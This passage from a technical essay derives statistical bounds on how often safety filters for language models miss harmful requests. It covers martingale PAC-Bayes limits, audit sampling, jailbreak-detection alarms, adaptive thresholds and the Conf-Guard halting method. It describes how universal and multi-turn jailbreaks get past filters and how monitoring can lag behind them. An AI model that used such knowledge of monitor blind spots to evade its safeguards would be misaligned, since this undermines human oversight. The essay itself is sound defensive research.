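| Unguarded model | 200 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| Guarded model | 400 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Guarded model, universal jailbreak public | about 200 | about 1.50 | about 1.40 |

Because of the last row, Clymer and colleagues continue the evaluation after release. Testers keep searching for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets, and the developer must correct the deployment within a month of a warning. In their simulation, which uses example figures, risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears, because large projects take attackers a long time. They leave open how to handle harms that need only a few requests.

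Sharma and colleagues offer a simpler model, in which an attacker must complete a series of steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If only detailed answers help, the attacker completes all ten steps of a ten-step task 0.6% of the time. This assumes that the steps are independent, but a universal jailbreak would make them dependent.

These models are also subject to sampling error. With 60 independent testers, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives 95% confidence that, at every hour on the curve, the true share who have succeeded is at most 16 percentage points above the observed share. Clymer and colleagues rely on deliberately cautious inputs and expert judgement instead of such a bound, and they describe their parameters as highly uncertain. In the example above, the result depends as much on attackers' willingness to spend 400 hours as on anything the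 testers measure, and no red-team exercise can estimate that willingness.

The case also depends on the safeguards staying switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed, in its own risk report, a case where they were off. Counting prompts or attackers does not cover traffic that never passes through the filter.

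## Bounding and watching a stream of live requests

Catoni's proof uses independence in only one step, where it replaces the average of a product with the product of the averages. That step also works under a weaker condition, which live requests satisfy even when users choose each prompt in response to the filter's earlier verdicts.

### Catoni's bound without independence

The harmful requests in a live stream are numbered from 1 to T. X_t is 1 if the filter misses request t and 0 otherwise, and p_t is the probability of that miss given everything that happened before request t. If the user draws prompts from D, p_t is the ordinary miss rate R. If the user has found a template that always gets past the filter and is about to reuse it, p_t is 1.

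Write s = λ/T and c = 1 − e^(−s). As in the i.i.d. proof, the average of e^(−sX_t), given the past, is exactly 1 − c·p_t. Now define the running score

$$W_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{e^{-sX_t}}{1-c\,p_t}.$$

Each new factor averages 1 whatever came before it, so the expected next value of W is always its present value. A quantity with this property is a martingale. W starts at 1, so it still averages 1 after T requests, and the rest of Catoni's proof goes through. If k is the number of misses, averaged over the posterior if there is more than one filter, then with probability at least 1 − β

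$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\;\le\;\frac{1-\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{s\,k+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\beta)}{T}\right)}{1-e^{-s}} .$$

This is Catoni's formula with the average of the p_t in place of R. For a fixed filter with 20 misses in 2,000 requests and λ = 1,000, the limit is 1.65%, as before.

*PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues, 2011) extended PAC-Bayes from i.i.d. data to martingales, and *Online PAC-Bayes Learning* (Haddouche and Guedj, 2022) later adapted classical PAC-Bayes results to dependent data. The binary-KL bound in the 2011 paper requires p_t to be the same for every request, which stops being true as soon as users learn. The same paper's Hoeffding-type bound allows p_t to vary, but it doesn't tighten when misses are rare. It gives about 4.0% in the same example, even with the best λ.

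The exact held-out limit doesn't carry over either. Suppose the chance of a miss is just above 0.99% until the first miss, then rises just enough that the average over 300 requests exceeds the one-miss limit of 1.57%. The exact limit is then false about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. For the same reason, the auditor can no longer pick the best λ in hindsight, even for a single filter, and has to fix it in advance or accept a looser bound that covers a grid of values.

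The KL term still accounts for a developer choosing among filters after seeing the stream. But for a filter that was not in use, p_t is the chance that it would have missed a request written against a different filter, so the bound doesn't show how users would have responded to the chosen filter.

### Limits that hold at every moment

An auditor watching a live stream will want to check the limit every day and stop when it looks good or bad. An ordinary bound doesn't allow this, because it holds only for a sample size chosen in advance.

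Ville's inequality removes the restriction. For a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/β is at most β. The proof in *SCARCE* (2026) stops the process the first time it reaches 1/β. The stopped process still averages at most 1, so the probability that it reached 1/β is at most β. Markov's inequality gives the same bound for a single moment, so checking at every moment doesn't weaken the bound.

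Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023) turn this into a general theorem that covers the score W in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*. The auditor fixes s, and with probability at least 1 − β the formula above holds for every T at once. When the miss rate drifts, s has to stay constant, because changing it would weight some requests more than others and the formula would no longer bound the plain average. With s constant, the bound is tightest near the sample size that s was chosen for. With s = 0.5 and a steady 1% of requests missed, the bound is 2.78% after 500 requests, 1.65% after 2,000 and 1.31% after 20,000. An s chosen for 20,000 requests would have given 1.18% at that point.

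Chugg and colleagues also give a version of the binary-KL bound that is valid at all times and needs no λ. It requires i.i.d. data, and it raises the limit for 20 misses in 2,000 from 2.09% to about 3.4%. For live traffic, the fixed-λ form is tighter and valid under weaker assumptions.

### A quiet period followed by a jailbreak

These bounds limit the average over requests that have already arrived. The proof does not connect p_t for the next request to its earlier values.

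Suppose an auditor labels every harmful request in a stream and sets s = 0.25, which suits about 10,000 requests. The filter misses 1% of the first 9,000. Someone then posts a jailbreak, and the filter misses 30% from that point on.

| Harmful requests so far | Misses so far | Limit on the average so far | Chance of missing the next request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 | 1.58% | 1% |
| 9,000 | 90 | 1.28% | 30% |
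| 9,100 | 120 | 1.64% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 390 | 4.52% | 30% |

Every limit in the table holds. After 9,100 requests the average chance of a miss is about 1.3%, below the limit of 1.64%, although nearly a third of new harmful requests are getting through. The average is still low because it includes the long quiet period before the change.

Shorter windows help. If the auditor had planned in advance to calculate a separate limit for each block of 1,000 requests, the limit for the last block would be 34%. But this limit applies only to the block just finished, and the next jailbreak could make it obsolete within a day.

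### Finding misses after release

In the example, the auditor sees every miss. After release, the misses are mixed in with the harmless requests the filter allowed, and the developer can find them only by labelling allowed traffic.

The simplest method is to toss a biased coin after each allowed request and label the request if it comes up heads. If heads has probability q and the labels reveal K misses, K/q is an unbiased estimate of the total number of misses M. The martingale argument also gives a limit. With probability at least 1 − β,

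$$M\;\le\;\frac{s\,K+\ln(1/\beta)}{-\ln(1-c\,q)} .$$

Here the auditor's coin is the only source of randomness, so the limit holds however users behave. It also bounds the actual number of misses, not just the average chance of one. If nobody acts on the labels until the period ends, the labelling can't influence what users send, so the auditor can use the exact binomial limit instead. For K = 0, this is the largest M for which (1 − q)^M is at least β.

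Suppose that in one month a filter allows a million requests, ten of them harmful, and blocks another 990 harmful ones. Its miss rate is 1%. An auditor who labels 1% of the allowed requests, about 10,000, will find no misses about 90% of the time. In that case, the exact upper limit is 298 misses, or a miss rate of up to 23%. To bring the limit below 2%, the auditor would need to label about 133,000 requests and find no misses, which would happen only 24% of the time.

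Labelling suspicious requests more often seems an obvious improvement, and Seldin and colleagues explain why it is legitimate. If each labelled item is weighted by the inverse of its selection probability, the errors in the running total form a martingale. This holds even if the auditor changes the probabilities in response to earlier labels, for example by labelling more of the requests that resemble a miss found last week.

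Suppose a second classifier flags 10,000 of the million allowed requests, including eight of the ten misses. The auditor labels all the flagged requests and a random 1% of the rest, about 19,900 in all. This reduces the standard deviation of the estimate to 14 misses, from 22 for a uniform sample of the same size, and reveals eight misses the developer can learn from. But it doesn't help the certificate. If the auditor finds no misses in the sample of unflagged traffic, that traffic could still contain 298, so the upper limit on the miss rate is 24%. A uniform sample of 19,900 with no misses would give 13%. The limit has to allow for misses that both classifiers overlook, and only random labelling of unflagged requests can rule those out.

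### Alarms

The same labelled sample can serve as an alarm. If the filter receives a thousand harmful requests a month and its certified miss rate is at most 1.45%, it should miss no more than about 14.5 of them on average. A 1% sample would then contain 0.145 misses on average, and two or more in about one month in a hundred. A developer who raises an alarm whenever a month's sample contains two or more misses would have a false alarm about once in eight years.

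| True miss rate | Labelled misses expected in a month | Chance of an alarm that month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 26% |
| 30% | 3 | 80% |
| 90% | 9 | 99.9% |

The alarm would probably catch a jailbreak as bad as the one above within a month, but a rise to 10% could go unnoticed for most of a year.

A test of exchangeability needs no labels. One version, a conformal test martingale, ranks each new request's filter score among all the scores so far. If the requests are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, whatever the earlier ranks were. The auditor starts with one unit of play money and bets against exchangeability, for example by multiplying the money by 4 when a score lands in the top tenth and by 2/3 when it doesn't. If the requests are exchangeable, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the money is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, it then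 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

If a new jailbreak suddenly put 40% of scores in the top tenth, the money would typically reach 100 within about 15 requests. But the money shrinks while the requests aren't changing, so the auditor has to restart the bet regularly, and each restart has its own 1% chance of a false alarm. The test also weakens after a change, because it ranks later requests against a history that gradually fills with the new ones.

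The main difficulty is again that harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful and all the harmful ones move into the top tenth of scores, the share of scores there rises only from 10% to 10.09%. Even the best possible bet would need about a million requests to detect this. Testing only blocked requests, where harmful ones are much more common, gives earlier warning of people searching for a way past the filter, but not of people who have copied a method that works.

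The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure detection. An alarm may also be unrelated to misses, since a new product feature or the start of the school year changes traffic too.

### Moving the threshold automatically

Instead of waiting for an alarm, a developer can adjust the blocking threshold after every labelled harmful request. Let h_t be the threshold on a harm score between 0 and 1, above which the filter blocks. For a target miss rate α and a step size γ, the rule known as adaptive conformal inference sets

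$$h_{t+1}=h_t+\gamma(\alpha-X_t).$$

A miss makes the filter stricter, and each catch loosens it slightly. Once the threshold falls to zero the filter blocks everything and can't miss, so the threshold never goes below −γ. Adding up the steps then gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}X_t\;\le\;\alpha+\frac{h_1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This bound uses only arithmetic, not probability, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the threshold. With α = 1%, γ = 0.01 and a starting threshold of 0.5, the filter misses at most 2.02% of the first 5,000 harmful requests.

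The rule can achieve that average while a few persistent attackers make the product almost unusable for everyone. Suppose a jailbreak gives every request that uses it a score of 0.05. The filter misses 46 of these in a row before the threshold drops far enough to block them. At that threshold it also blocks nearly everything else, including most harmless requests. After about 54 catches, the threshold rises above 0.05 and the filter misses another.

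The rule also requires the developer to detect every miss. If the developer labels only 1% of allowed traffic, each miss found has to count as 100, so a step of γ = 0.01 becomes a jump across the whole scale. Reducing γ to 0.0001 keeps the jumps small, but bringing the second term down to one percentage point would then take about 500,000 harmful requests, or about 42 years at a thousand a month. With sampled labels, the limit would also hold only on average.

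### Halting whole conversations

Conf-Guard, from Zhang and colleagues, halts a conversation when its safety score falls to a threshold. It treats each conversation as one item. To set the threshold, the developer collects n recorded attacks and marks the last turn in each at which halting would still have been in time. For a 95% guarantee, the developer chooses the least strict threshold that halts at least 0.95(n + 1) of these attacks in time.

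If a new attack is exchangeable with the recorded ones, Conf-Guard halts it in time with probability at least 95%. With the 416 recorded attacks in the main experiments, the threshold has to stop at least 397 of them. With only 15 recorded attacks, it would have to stop at least 15.2, which is impossible, so the method halts every conversation before the first reply. A useful 95% guarantee requires at least 19 recorded attacks, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99.

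This probability is only an average over possible sets of recorded attacks. With 416 attacks and a 5% target, the true miss rate is above 6.6% for about one set in 20. A developer who wants an ordinary certificate should therefore quote 6.6%.

The score combines two signals. One is an existing classifier's estimate that the turn is a jailbreak. The other is the turn's average distance from the five most similar turns in a collection of harmless ones, which measures how unusual it is. Halting when either signal crosses its own threshold preserves the guarantee without correction. Halting only when both do requires a Bonferroni correction, so each signal must meet 97.5%.

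Zhang and colleagues tested 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting and found no violations of the guarantee. Most of the attacks came from a language model using 13 known multi-turn strategies, and others used prompts written by human red-teamers. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when each guard was set to halt 5% of harmless conversations.

| Attacks and target model | Best single classifier | Conf-Guard |
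|---|---|---|
| Automated, GPT | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Automated, Gemini | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Automated, GPT instructed to comply | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Automated, Gemini instructed to comply | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Human-written prompts, Gemini | 31.4% | 19.8% |
| Human-written prompts, Gemini instructed to comply | 56.2% | 47.2% |

The last two rows show that Conf-Guard can guarantee stopping 95% of the human-written attacks only by halting many more than 5% of harmless conversations. A second version runs before the model replies, so it has to halt at the first malicious prompt, which is closer to the job of a harmful-request filter. At the same 5% rate of false halts, it was too late for between 2% and 62% of attacks, depending on the dataset.

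Zhang and colleagues name new jailbreak techniques as a main limitation and leave methods for handling the resulting shift to future work.

### When a certificate lapses

An issuer can turn these results into conditions for withdrawing a certificate, and should publish them with it.

Any change to the filter's weights, instructions or threshold ends the certificate, unless the new filter still blocks everything the old one blocked. In that case, as with a stricter threshold or an added blocklist, it can't miss more of the requests drawn from D, so the old limit still holds. For other changes, replaying last month's traffic through the new filter gives a valid limit for that traffic only. Ray shows that when blocking changes what comes next, scores recorded on fixed traffic may not show the real trade-off between misses and false blocks. Changing the policy that defines harm also ends the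 certificate, even if the filter stays the same, because it changes which requests count as misses.

When a new attack family appears, the developer should calculate how common it can become before the bound on the miss rate exceeds what the customer accepts. Suppose the certified limit is 1.45% and the customer can accept 2%. If the new attack always succeeds and the other requests still follow D, the formula for a minority of adaptive users allows the attack to make up at most 0.56% of harmful requests. At a thousand harmful requests a month, that allows five uses of the attack, and a sixth would push the bound above 2%. Once the developer knows the attack's template, searching the logs for it takes far less work than labelling a random sample, although the search will miss reworded copies.

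Two labelled misses in a month should suspend the certificate until the auditor has drawn a new sample from current traffic. An exchangeability alarm alone is weaker evidence, since the change it detects may be harmless. It should prompt extra labelling, and the certificate should lapse if the issuer can't do the labelling promptly.

A certificate also needs an expiry date, because a lack of alarms is weak evidence at first. With the 1% sample above, a miss rate of 30% would have only about a 4% chance of going undetected for two months. Ruling out a rate of 10% with similar confidence would take ten months. An issuer who certifies a miss rate of 2% can't renew the certificate just because no alarm has gone off, and needs a new audit.

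The risk of issuing a false certificate also grows with each renewal. If the audits are independent, twelve monthly certificates, each with up to a 5% chance of being false, have up to a 46% chance of including at least one false one. To keep the chance for the whole year at 5%, the issuer can allow each certificate a 0.42% chance of being false. An audit of 300 harmful requests with no misses then supports a limit on the miss rate of 1.81% instead of 0.99%.
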